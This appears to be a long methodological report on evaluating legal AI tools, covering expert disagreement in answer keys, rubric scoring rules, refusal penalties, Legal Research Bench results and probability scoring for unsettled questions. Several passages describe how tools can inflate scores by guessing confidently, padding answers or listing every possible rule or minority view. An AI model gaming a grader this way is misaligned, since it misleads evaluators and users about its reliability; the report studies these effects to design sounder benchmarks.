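Discussion is the best way to bring out missing facts and overlooked authorities. But people who have talked a question through are no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that outsiders would agree. Zanoli and colleagues cite a study by Lee and others (2022) in which pairs of annotators negotiated their own guidelines. Agreement rose within the pairs but fell sharply between members of different pairs. In their own project, Zanoli and colleagues had all nine lawyers negotiate the guidelines together.

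Keeping every answer preserves the most information, but it also preserves mistakes. If the evaluator had stored only the five lawyers' first answers about the sales manager, the 3–2 split would have made the law look more unsettled than it was. The distribution of answers is most useful when it is taken after the second round and stored with the first answers and the reasons for any change.

*I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) found that every legal dataset it reviewed had removed all traces of disagreement among annotators. Practice has improved since then. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* and *Swiss4Arg* both published every annotator's labels along with the final ones. An evaluator can likewise publish each expert's answers and still use a single reference answer wherever the panel agrees.

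### Disputed passages in French judgments

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* shows how much disagreement an adjudicated answer key can hide. Three of its authors, all trained in French civil law, judged whether passages from court decisions applied particular articles of the Civil Code without citing them. Two experts judged each of the 1,015 pairs of passage and article, and the third settled the 339 on which they disagreed.

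The first two experts agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, with a kappa of .33. One said "yes" to 50% of them and the other to 67%. This difference in strictness alone would have limited kappa to about .66, even if the stricter expert had said "yes" only to pairs that the other also accepted. The pairs were also unusually hard, because the researchers had kept only those that an AI model had accepted as implicit citations.

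The third expert sided with the stricter of the first two in 73.5% of the disputes, but was stricter than both. The published totals imply that this expert rejected 240 of the 256 pairs that only the more lenient expert had accepted, and 74 of the 83 that only the stricter one had accepted. A rule that accepted a pair only if the first two experts both did would have matched the final key on 990 of the 1,015 pairs. The third expert never reviewed the 425 pairs that both had accepted, and might have rejected some of them.

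The adjudicator's recorded reasons are more informative than the labels. In 147 disputes (43%), the adjudicator decided that the passage only stated facts or a party's claims and contained no judicial reasoning. The line between fact and law is hard to draw in such passages. One disputed passage concerned a company that had refused to perform a contract because of a power cut. The court held that the refusal was unjustified because nobody had shown that the company had been permanently without electricity. One expert did not think the court was applying a legal rule. The other thought it was applying the rule that only a sufficiently serious breach excuses the other side from performing, and the adjudicator agreed.

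Another 18% of the disputes arose because a different body of law governed the case. One court had used a Civil Code phrase about written proof, but the case concerned consumer credit, which has its own rules. A lawyer can check which rules apply, so these disputes may be easier to resolve than the ones about fact and law.

The researchers then compared a program's answers with the key. The program, which combined four language models, wrongly answered "yes" for 66 pairs. The paper stresses that 45 of these false positives, about two-thirds, came from the disputed third of the dataset. This overstates the contrast, because most disputes ended in "no" and only a "no" pair can produce a false positive. The program was wrong on 14.3% of the disputed "no" pairs and 8.4% of the undisputed ones, so its error rate was 1.7 times as high on the disputed pairs. For each of the 45 disputed false positives,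 one of the two original experts had also answered "yes".

### When an apparent error is correct

Wilde and colleagues calibrated an AI grader to decide whether factual claims were true, and it often rejected claims that the human experts had accepted. To check whether these rejections were really errors, senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of them. In 60% of these cases, the AI grader was right or the claim was ambiguous in an identifiable way. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

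Wilde and colleagues also report that about 85% of all claims the AI grader flagged as false were false or at least open to reasonable challenge. This higher figure includes flags that the experts agreed with from the start. Together, the two percentages imply that the experts initially agreed with roughly five in eight of all flags.

The results are good evidence that the answer key contained mistakes, but they don't show how many. The 60% combines claims that were wrong with claims that were merely ambiguous, and the guidelines told the experts to accept ambiguous claims. The AI grader could therefore have a sensible reason for rejecting an ambiguous claim and still violate the guidelines. The review also covered only claims that the grader had rejected, so it couldn't find false claims that both the grader and the experts had accepted.

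An evaluator can check a legal answer key the same way, by giving senior lawyers a sample of apparent errors without saying which answer came from the key. The sample should cover every tool and include some apparently correct answers, to avoid the uneven checking that affected LaborBench.

It also helps to have a lawyer who wasn't on the panel answer the questions. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that even an independent expert scores lower on questions where the experts behind the key disagreed. If the outside lawyer matches the key on 75% of the disputed questions, a tool that scores 70% on them looks much better than it would against a standard of 100%.

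### Six dermatologists and one photograph

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues kept specialists' disagreement in the answer key. Their data came from a test in which AI systems identified skin conditions from photographs, choosing among 419 possibilities. For each case, several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought plausible.

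The usual method turns those rankings into a single answer by giving a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third. In one case, four of six dermatologists listed hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and five listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer. If tied conditions each get full points, hemangioma wins by 3.5 points to 3.33. The answer in the key would then be hemangioma, and a system could get full marks without mentioning melanoma.

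Stutz and colleagues instead used statistical models to generate 1,000 versions of the key, each weighting the conditions in a way consistent with the dermatologists' rankings. They then checked in how many versions a system's three suggestions included the leading condition. For the photograph above, a system that omitted melanoma succeeded in 70% of the versions under one statistical model and 52% under another. A system that listed both conditions succeeded in at least 99% under either model.

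In at least a quarter of the cases, the leading condition changed between versions. Overall accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favorable versions. The results also depended on how much the researchers trusted the dermatologists. They couldn't measure this, so they tested several levels of trust.

Lawyers can rank possible outcomes too, and an evaluator can apply the basic idea without a statistical model by scoring every tool separately against each panelist's answers. This gives a range of scores for each tool. If the ranking of two tools depends on whose answers serve as the key, the evaluator shouldn't declare a winner. The melanoma example also shows why the key should include a minority answer with serious consequences. A manager told only that the clause is enforceable may turn down a job that a court would have allowed.

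The analogy is limited because the votes mean something different in dermatology. A patient either has melanoma or doesn't, and a laboratory can usually find out by examining tissue. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found that dermatologists agreed less about images that AI systems had misclassified, with a Fleiss' kappa of .275 compared with .456 for a control group. That resembles the French result, but tissue tests had confirmed the correct diagnosis for 245 of the 254 difficult images from one dataset, even though the specialists disagreed about them.

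No experiment can settle whether fifty miles is reasonable. The 4–1 vote on the sales manager's clause records what five lawyers think, and it doesn't mean a court has an 80% chance of enforcing it. If the state's highest court later rules on a similar clause, the old votes will still be a useful record of how unsettled the question was.

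## Scoring answers that are partly correct

Many responses contain only part of the reference answer, and some add mistakes. Suppose a sales manager in Minnesota signed a noncompete on August 1, 2023, and asks on December 1, 2026, whether the employer can enforce it. A tool replies, "No. Minnesota banned noncompetes signed on or after July 1, 2023, and the FTC's national ban voids yours too." The conclusion is right, but the response cites no statute, and the FTC has removed its rule.

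A rubric for this question might be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Concludes that the employer can't enforce the clause (essential) | 3 |
| States that the ban covers clauses signed on or after July 1, 2023 | 2 |
| Cites the Minnesota statute that contains the ban | 2 |
| Explains that the statute's exemption for business partners doesn't apply | 1 |
| States that the FTC's ban is in force | −2 |

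The same response gets very different scores under the four usual scoring rules:

| Scoring rule | What the grader does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Checks only the conclusion | 100% |
| Ordered scale | Places the whole response at one of several levels | 20–50% |
| Weighted score | Adds up the points for the criteria it meets | 63%, or 38% after the deduction |
| All-pass | Gives credit only if it meets every required criterion | 0% |

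Right-or-wrong scoring is quick, and graders rarely disagree, but it gives full credit to lucky guesses and ignores the mistake about the FTC.

The ordered scale comes from the Thai Bar Council's exam rules, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues used for their Thai benchmark. A right answer with "somewhat acceptable" reasoning earns 2 to 5 points out of 10. A wrong answer with good reasoning earns 2 to 4, while a right answer with unusable reasoning earns at most 1. Giving reasoning this much weight makes sense for an exam in legal reasoning, but less sense when a worker will act on the conclusion. Graders can also disagree where a scale's levels are vague. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a study in which three examiners applied the Thai rules to 15 answers. Their agreement was .75 where the rules were explicit but .36 overall.

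### Writing the criteria

Each criterion should test one thing. If a criterion reads "cites the statute and explains the exemption", graders will disagree about a response that does only one. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, requires criteria that cover a single point and that most readers would judge the same way, which rules out "discusses Minnesota law well". According to Nagl's review, graders agree more often on yes-or-no criteria than on partial credit, although this is partly because a yes-or-no verdict discards information.

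Splitting a criterion can change the weighted score. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task in which an AI system reviews the contracts of a company that is about to be sold. Its rubric has 57 criteria for nine legal issues, with four to nine criteria per issue. If each criterion earned one point, some issues would count more than twice as much as others because the rubric divides them more finely. An all-pass score, which requires a response to meet every criterion, avoids this problem because splitting a criterion doesn't change what the response must do to pass.

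Minor criteria can also outweigh the main one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a response that names the wrong capital of France outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Giving the main criterion more points helps only if the rubric's author chooses the points well. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert rubrics with a five-person panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In ten of the rubrics, the criteria the panel rated less necessary tended to carry more weight.

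It is therefore safer to mark a few criteria as essential and fail any response that misses one, whatever its total score. A criterion is essential if getting it wrong would lead the user to do the wrong thing. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a language model, given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, awarded three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examination committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends defining such errors before grading starts, though nobody has tested whether this would have caught the errors in the Polish judgments.

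One mistake can also make a response fail several criteria. A tool that wrongly dates Minnesota's ban to July 2024 would logically conclude that the manager's clause is enforceable. German examination law forbids examiners to penalize such a follow-on error as a separate mistake. An evaluator of AI tools should still mark the conclusion wrong, because the manager may rely on it, but should count one mistake rather than two when reporting how often the tool errs.

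Even a careful rubric can rank answers badly. In another study that Nagl reviews, attorneys graded answers written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely reflected it. The researchers had created the levels by instructing a model to write better or worse, so every aspect of quality changed at once. Real tools differ more in which issues they miss, and a rubric is better at showing those differences.

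### Deducting for false additions

If a rubric only awards points, a tool can raise its score by listing every rule that might apply. Negative criteria make this risky. *ExecRubrics* (2026) uses the usual formula:

weighted score = (points earned − points deducted) ÷ total positive points

Suppose a correct addition earns 1 point and a false one loses *d* points. Adding a doubtful statement then raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct is greater than *d* ÷ (1 + *d*). With no deduction, any chance above zero is enough. With a deduction of 1 point, the chance must exceed 50%, and with 3 points it must exceed 75%.

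Negative criteria catch only the mistakes their author foresaw. The grader should therefore also list any other false legal statement and rate how serious it is, for example with the severity scale for stale authority. Vals AI's *VLAIR* is stricter. Its accuracy criterion, worth half of the total score, requires a response to have no incorrect elements. This covers unforeseen mistakes, but a wrong page number violates the criterion just as a wrong conclusion does.

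Graders can easily misread negative criteria. *LexRubric* (2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, spends several paragraphs explaining that a response "meets" a negative criterion when it contains the problem and should lose points. Evaluators also need to decide whether to cap deductions. *PLawBench* (2026) deducts 3 points each time a response asks the client a vague, generic question, up to 6 points, but takes away all the points if the response encourages the client to fabricate evidence. A cap keeps one repeated fault from dominating the score. But once a response reaches the cap, further faults of that kind go unpenalized, so deductions for false legal statements shouldn't be capped.

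PRBench deducts points for true but irrelevant material, such as a discussion of a section of the tax code that doesn't apply. For factual reliability, it is better to report answer length separately rather than deduct points, since padding wastes the reader's time but doesn't make an answer less accurate.

### Refusals and partial refusals

Most benchmarks score a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this rewards guessing. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that declines to answer when unsure and one that guesses. The model that guesses scores higher because it gets some guesses right and loses no points for the rest. Developers choose and train models partly by such scores, so the grading encourages confident mistakes.

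The proposed remedy uses the same arithmetic as the deduction for false additions. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets *L* at 4 to test products that answer from a database, so a product should expect to gain from answering only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

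The penalty for wrong answers can change which system scores higher. A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested four models on 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a safeguard that made the model answer twice and refuse if the two answers were inconsistent. With no penalty, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 without the safeguard and 0.61 with it. With a penalty of 1, it scored 0.43 without the safeguard and 0.52 with it. These scores imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, but also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. The safeguard also lowered the other three models' scores when there was no penalty and raised them when there was one. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a change that removed most of the errors.

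The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the user. A lawyer who checks everything may welcome a good guess, but a tenant facing eviction tomorrow may be better off if the tool declines to answer and gives a phone number to call. Evaluators can report scores for several penalties, such as 0, 1 and 3, and say whether the ranking of tools changes.

Evaluators must also decide whether to tell the tool about the penalty. Telling it seems fairer but may have little effect. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised refusals from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the risk. Larger models in the follow-up did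 refuse more as the stakes rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 and no safeguard, all four still scored below the zero they would have got by always refusing. Because real users rarely state a penalty, an evaluator testing a finished product should usually leave it out.

The grader can score partial refusals by marking each criterion as met, not addressed or wrong. Suppose a response to the sales manager says that Minnesota's ban voids the clause but that the tool couldn't determine whether the exemption for business partners applies. It should get the points for the ban and 0 for the exemption, and score higher than a response that states the exemption incorrectly. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back when they shouldn't act, accepts partial refusals and requests for clarification. It fails agents that silently do nothing, because the user then has nothing to act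 on.

Penalties can favor tools that refuse to answer. With a penalty of 3, a tool that answers every question and gets 70% right scores −0.2, which is lower than the score of a tool that refuses everything. The report should therefore also state how often each tool refused and how accurate it was when it answered.

### Legal Research Bench

Legal Research Bench reports both weighted and all-pass scores, which shows how much the two can differ. Fifteen practicing attorneys, averaging 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed its 413 open-ended questions about US law. Each question took about four hours of attorney time. Drozdov and colleagues kept only questions objective enough for attorneys to agree on the answer.

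The rubrics have 9.4 criteria on average, each worth 1 to 3 points, and at least one 3-point criterion covers the central conclusion. The attorneys included a criterion only if they thought a correct answer had to meet it. A response passes only if it meets every criterion and a source check finds that every link is valid and leads to the authority claimed. A language model graded the responses after being compared with three attorneys.

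Thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered each question once. They could search the web and a database of court decisions and had up to three hours per question. The last column below gives the all-pass score expected from the weighted score if every rubric had nine equally difficult criteria and missing one made a response no more likely to miss another.

| Model | Weighted score | All-pass score | Expected all-pass if misses were independent |
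|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 42.9% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 40.0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 38.5% | 25% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.7% | 31.2% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.2% | 30.8% | 19% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 80.1% | 29.8% | 14% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.8% | 27.6% | 9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.4% | 25.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.9% | 23.2% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.4% | 20.8% | 8% |
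| Kimi K2.6 | 75.3% | 15.5% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.8% | 15.3% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 12.6% | 3% |

Newer models do better. By November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Drozdov and colleagues' live leaderboard with an all-pass score of 55.8%.

The ranking depends somewhat on the scoring rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest weighted score but is third on all-pass, though its weighted lead is only 0.2 points, far too small to matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about four points ahead of GLM-5.1 on the weighted score and about four points behind on all-pass. Small differences in all-pass scores also mean little. When Drozdov and colleagues compared each model with the next one down, question by question, only two of the twelve differences were statistically significant.

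The models' failures varied in seriousness. About 41% of failed responses missed at least one 3-point criterion, and about 6% met every criterion but failed the source check. The rest missed only criteria worth 1 or 2 points, many of which required a specific statute or controlling decision. Three models got an all-pass score of zero on a sample question about whether a trucking company can stop paying for leased trailers that broke down. Claude Opus 4.8 missed one of the 12 criteria, Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but cited no authority, and Grok 4.3 earned 76% of the points.

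Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.8 still had a weighted score of 63.0%, but its all-pass score fell to 8.7%. A buyer who saw only the weighted score might think the model didn't need search tools. But using the tools more didn't reliably help. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question, about four times as many as Claude Opus 4.8.

The benchmark awards only positive points, so adding a false statement doesn't lower the score unless it conflicts with a criterion or comes with a bad link. A refusal scores no better than a wrong answer. The reference answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. Models that wrote more tended to pass more often, but GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words. Drozdov and colleagues say the extra text is mostly headings, background and uncontested points, but their scores don't measure how many false statements it contains.

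### How the errors cluster

Responses can score high on individual criteria but low on all-pass scoring. If a response has a 90% chance of meeting each of nine criteria, and the chances are independent, it will meet all nine only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of the time, even though it will miss only about one criterion on average.

Every model in the table passed more often than it would have if it missed each criterion independently. For Claude Opus 4.8, the expected pass rate was about 24%, but the actual rate was 42.9%. Differences in rubric length explain some of the gap, because short rubrics are easier to pass. If half the rubrics had five criteria and half had thirteen, the expected rate would rise to about 29%. The rest of the gap means that misses are concentrated in some responses, which leaves more responses with none. The 57% of Claude Opus 4.8's responses that failed earned about 74% of their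 points on average.

There are at least two likely reasons. Some questions are harder for every model, and models tended to pass or fail the same questions (a correlation of 0.40). Criteria also depend on one another, since a response that overlooks a legal issue misses every criterion about it. The published totals don't show how much each reason contributes.

The same pattern appears in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses unpublished tasks from Harvey's benchmark. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. The public tasks have about 60 criteria each. If the unpublished tasks are similar and the misses were independent of one another, the model would have completed only about 10% of them.

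Clustering helps users who can tell which answers are likely to be incomplete, because they can concentrate their checking on those. Question type gives some indication. In Legal Research Bench, models passed 20.4% of the 116 questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, compared with 29.9% of the rest. Every model did worse on these questions. Longer rubrics don't explain the difference, because these questions had slightly fewer criteria than the others.

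This is limited evidence about how models handle conflicting authorities, because the category also includes questions that compare states or combine several bodies of law. On the 25 questions about conflicting precedents, models had a pass rate of 25.6% (95% confidence interval 14.2% to 37.8%), close to the overall rate of 27.2%. The questions also had agreed answers, so they don't show how models handle conflicts that no court has resolved.

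Models passed 28.7% of the 66 questions about whether a rule was still good law or how it had changed. That looks better than the German and Chinese results on outdated law, but these models could search for later decisions.

### When a partly correct answer is useful

Drozdov and colleagues justify all-pass scoring by arguing that in legal research "partial correctness does not translate to partial value". On the benchmark's website, they add that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it may seem sound while leaving out a critical point. Grupen and colleagues write that a report that finds eight of a deal's ten risks "is not 80% useful", since a missing risk could change the price.

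They are right about a reader who will act on the answer without checking it. But Grupen and colleagues also expect lawyers to delegate work to AI agents and review the results, and an incomplete draft can save a reviewer time. *Parthenon Law* (2026) makes this case for a system that does not meet the all-pass standard on Harvey's tasks. It compares the system's cost of $0.81 per matter with an estimated $4,399 for a lawyer, but leaves out the cost of review.

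Controlled trials are better evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which an AI assistant made people faster and more accurate at reviewing debt cases that a creditor could win because the defendant hadn't responded. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which 59 law students drafted documents much faster with GPT-4, with little change in quality. GPT-4 was far less reliable than current models, so even an imperfect draft can have value.

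The value of a partly correct answer depends on how well the reader checks it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which reviewers who overrated the drafter saved 21 minutes of checking per draft. The errors they missed added an average of 135 minutes of later work per draft, because an additional 22.5% of drafts went out with a defect that took 600 minutes to fix. The experiment's instructions set these times, so the result illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure it in a law office. Reviewers caught 89% of errors that left a visible duplicate in the draft, compared with 44–67% of other kinds. An omitted exception leaves no trace, so it may be especially hard to catch.

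*From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that lawyers who don't know where a tool tends to fail must either check everything or accept a significant risk. Neither an all-pass score nor a weighted one shows them where to look. Evaluators of a drafting tool should have lawyers correct its drafts, then record how long this takes and which errors remain.

### Two tools that change places

Suppose two tools each answer 100 questions. Every rubric has 10 points, 3 of them for the essential conclusion.

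| Responses | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (10 points) | 20 | 50 |
| Right conclusion but incomplete (8 points) | 70 | 20 |
| Wrong conclusion | 10 (5 points each) | 30 (3 points each) |
| False additions across all responses | 60 | 10 |

The better tool depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Tool A | Tool B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 90% | 70% | A |
| Ordered scale (3, 2 or 1 points for the three rows above) | 70% | 73% | B |
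| Weighted score, no deductions | 81% | 75% | A |
| Weighted score, 2 points off per false addition | 69% | 73% | B |
| All-pass | 20% | 50% | B |

Even the result on the ordered scale depends on an arbitrary choice about how much credit to give incomplete answers. If an incomplete answer with the right conclusion earned 80% of the credit for a complete one instead of two-thirds, A would lead.

All-pass scoring strongly favors B, although B reaches the wrong conclusion three times as often. No single score can represent both a worker who acts on the conclusion without checking it and a lawyer who wants a draft. The worker would be safer with A, unless A's false additions are serious. With A, the lawyer would have to remove 60 false statements but would start from the right conclusion more often.

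The evaluator should therefore report three results separately. The first is the number of responses with an essential error, split into wrong conclusions and missing conclusions. The second is completeness, measured by the share of required criteria met and the share of responses that met all of them. The third is the number of false additions at each level of severity. For A, the report would show 10 essential errors, 20 complete answers and 60 false additions, and for B it would show 30, 50 and 10.

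Buyers will still want a single score, and providing one is reasonable if the evaluator chooses it for a particular kind of user before seeing the results. If the evaluator also publishes the three components, buyers with different needs can recalculate the ranking.

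## Scoring questions that have no settled answer

The scoring rules for partly correct answers all need an agreed reference answer. Benchmark authors often get one by leaving out contested questions. Drozdov and colleagues, for example, kept only questions on which attorneys could agree. This makes grading more reliable, but the results can't show whether a tool detects that the law is unsettled or would give two users opposite answers to the same question.

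### Signs that a question is contested

The clearest sign of an unsettled legal question is a disagreement between appeals courts of equal rank, but the question is open only for courts that neither ruling binds.

Dissents are easier to collect in bulk. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from federal appeals in which one judge dissented, and estimate that about 13,000 decisions since 1950 would qualify. They discarded very short opinions because judges in those cases tend to split over simple procedural points. A dissent shows only that the question was open before the court ruled. The majority's view then binds the trial judges below that court, so the question should be answered as of a date before the decision.

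A dataset that records only how judges voted on the outcome can miss a disagreement about the law. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a certain time. Fifteen appeals judges heard the case, and 14 voted to allow the evidence. But according to the National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026), the judges split seven to seven on whether the police had conducted a search, and one judge took no position.

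A reversal on appeal is weaker evidence, since the lower court may simply have made a mistake. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) counts 41 reversals among 56 Supreme Court decisions from the term that began in October 2024, and explains that the Court tends to take cases it suspects a lower court got wrong.

Court records also miss questions that no court has ruled on, perhaps because the parties settled every case that raised them. Only a panel of experts can identify these questions.

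The evaluator should record which point is in dispute, because a case can raise both settled and contested questions. Police access to days or months of phone location records has counted as a search since 2018, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court held on June 29, 2026 that access to a few hours of records was also a search. The vote was 6–3, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The justices did not decide whether the warrant was reasonable and sent that question back to the appeals court, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

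### One contested question under four scoring rules

Suppose ten employment lawyers have read the same materials on the sales manager's eighteen-month, fifty-mile noncompete. Seven expect a court to enforce it and three don't. An evaluator could score a tool's response in four ways:

- Accept any answer that the panel considers defensible.
- Require the main positions and who holds them. Here each position earns 1 point if the response gives its main reason and 1 point if the response says who holds it.
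- Compare the response's stated confidence with the spread of expert opinion.
- Record the response, wait for a court to decide, and score it against the ruling.

The last two rules can both use the Brier score, which measures the error in a stated probability, so a lower score is better. In the table, a flat "yes" counts as 100% and "it could go either way" counts as 50%. The fullest response reads, "Probably yes, about 70%. An appeals court enforced a two-year ban on a sales manager, and most employment lawyers think its reasoning covers this clause. A minority, mainly lawyers who represent workers, think fifty miles restricts a salesperson's livelihood too much."

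| Response | Any defensible answer | Positions and holders | Expected Brier score against the panel | Brier score if a court enforces | Brier score if a court refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, a court would enforce it." | Pass | 0 of 4 | .30 | 0 | 1 |
| "No, a court would refuse." | Pass | 0 of 4 | .70 | 1 | 0 |
| "It could go either way." | Pass | 0 of 4 | .25 | .25 | .25 |
| "Probably yes, about 70%," with both positions | Pass | 4 of 4 | .21 | .09 | .49 |

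When both answers to a yes-or-no question are defensible, accepting any defensible answer gives the evaluator no information, because a tool that guesses at random always passes. The rule is more useful when there are many possible answers. If a tool is asked for the longest noncompete that a local court would enforce, the panel might accept anything from twelve to twenty-four months and reject five years. The rule also works as a minimum standard, because a response that relies on an overruled decision should fail whichever side it takes.

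### Requiring the main positions

A lawyer who writes a memo on an open question normally sets out the competing views, so a rubric can require a tool to do the same. What the rubric should list depends on why the question is open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with no precise boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because there is no exact height at which it starts to apply.

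For an ambiguous term, the rubric can list the possible readings. One American insurance case depended on whether "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. The word could mean altering land for its looks, maintaining its natural features or changing the environment more generally. When a judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT, the answer was an unqualified yes, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. Neither answer set out the competing readings.

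The rubric should require an answer to give the facts that count for and against enforcement, such as the size of the sales manager's territory, and to identify which of them the lawyers weigh differently. A list of definitions of "reasonable" wouldn't help the manager, because the word is mostly vague.

A response should name who holds each position, because "some argue" could refer to two appeals courts or to one blog post. Names also give graders a claim to check. If a response attributes a view to a court that never adopted it, the grader should record a false statement.

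The main weakness of this rule is that a tool can collect points by adding a minority view to every answer. Evaluators can limit this by deciding in advance which positions count, such as those that at least one court has adopted or that at least two of ten experts still hold after the second round. A response should earn nothing for any other position, and should lose credit if it presents a fringe view as credible.

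### Comparing confidence with the spread of opinion

For a single question, the Brier score is

(outcome − stated probability)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. To score a response against the panel, the grader can imagine picking one of the ten lawyers at random and treating that lawyer's answer as the outcome. Seven times in ten the outcome is "enforce", and three times in ten it is "refuse". The expected scores are then:

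- 70% confidence: .7 × (1 − .7)² + .3 × (0 − .7)² = .063 + .147 = .21
- 50% confidence: .7 × .25 + .3 × .25 = .25
- Certainty: .7 × 0 + .3 × 1 = .30

Stating the panel's actual split gives the lowest expected score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. The property depends on squaring the difference between outcome and probability. If the penalty were the absolute difference, stating 70% would score .42 and stating certainty would score .30, so exaggerating would give a better score.

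No response can have an expected score below .21 on this question, because the lawyers themselves disagree. The expected score equals .21 plus the squared distance between the stated probability and 70%. The "either way" answer is .04 worse than the best possible, the flat "yes" .09 worse and the flat "no" .49 worse. This excess is better to report than the raw score because the minimum changes with the question. The minimum is .25 for a panel that splits five to five and .09 for one that splits nine to one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives .15 to .20 as the usual range for the best human forecasters, so .21 would look mediocre even though it is the best possible score here.

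The evaluator also needs a probability to score, and most responses contain only words. One option is to ask the tool for a percentage, which is simple but tests something that users rarely request. The other is to fix a conversion table before grading, with "probably" as 70% and "almost certainly" as 95%, for instance. Readers interpret these words differently, so small differences in scores mean little. The panel's figure is also rough. If seven of ten lawyers favor enforcement, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such lawyers who favor it runs from about 35% to 93%. The method can therefore identify a tool that is badly overconfident over many questions, but it can't show whether 60% or 75% was the better answer to one of them.

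A more basic objection is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. Dworkin would have said that the three dissenting lawyers may be right. The two numbers can differ even if nobody is mistaken. Suppose all ten lawyers think there is a 60% chance that a court will enforce the clause, so all ten answer "yes". A tool that gives 60% agrees with every expert but scores .16, while a tool that gives 100% gets a perfect 0.

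The objection is correct, but the comparison is still useful. An evaluator can score two questions separately. The first is what share of experienced employment lawyers in this state would expect a court to enforce the clause. The panel's votes are the right standard for that question because it is about opinion. The second is how likely a court is to enforce the clause. Only rulings can test that answer, although the panel's average stated probability is a reasonable stand-in until a court decides. Neither score shows whether the majority has the better legal argument.

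### Waiting for a court to rule

Scoring a tool's answer against a later ruling follows Holmes's view of law as a prediction of what courts will do. The answer has to be recorded before the ruling, because news of the outcome quickly reaches search results and legal databases. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably work. In an example from *TEMPO* (2026), a model had to forecast a disability-benefits case as of June 4, 2018, but the evidence it listed included a petition to the Supreme Court dated October 1 of that year.

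The National Law Review avoided this in its *Chatrie* test by publishing the forecasts on June 17, 2026, twelve days before the decision. Three legal research tools, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé (from the maker of Lexis+), received the same briefs and oral argument transcript. All three predicted that the Supreme Court would reverse, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court reversed 6–3.

This is weak evidence of skill, and the article warns against drawing conclusions from one case. The Court had reversed in 73% of its cases in the previous term, so "reverse" would have been a sensible guess for someone who hadn't read the briefs. The tools' opinions also suggested that the Court would demand more judicial oversight of the later steps, when police narrowed the location data. That bears on whether the warrant was reasonable, which the justices left undecided. Because the prompt asked for high,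 medium or low confidence instead of a percentage, nobody can calculate a Brier score.

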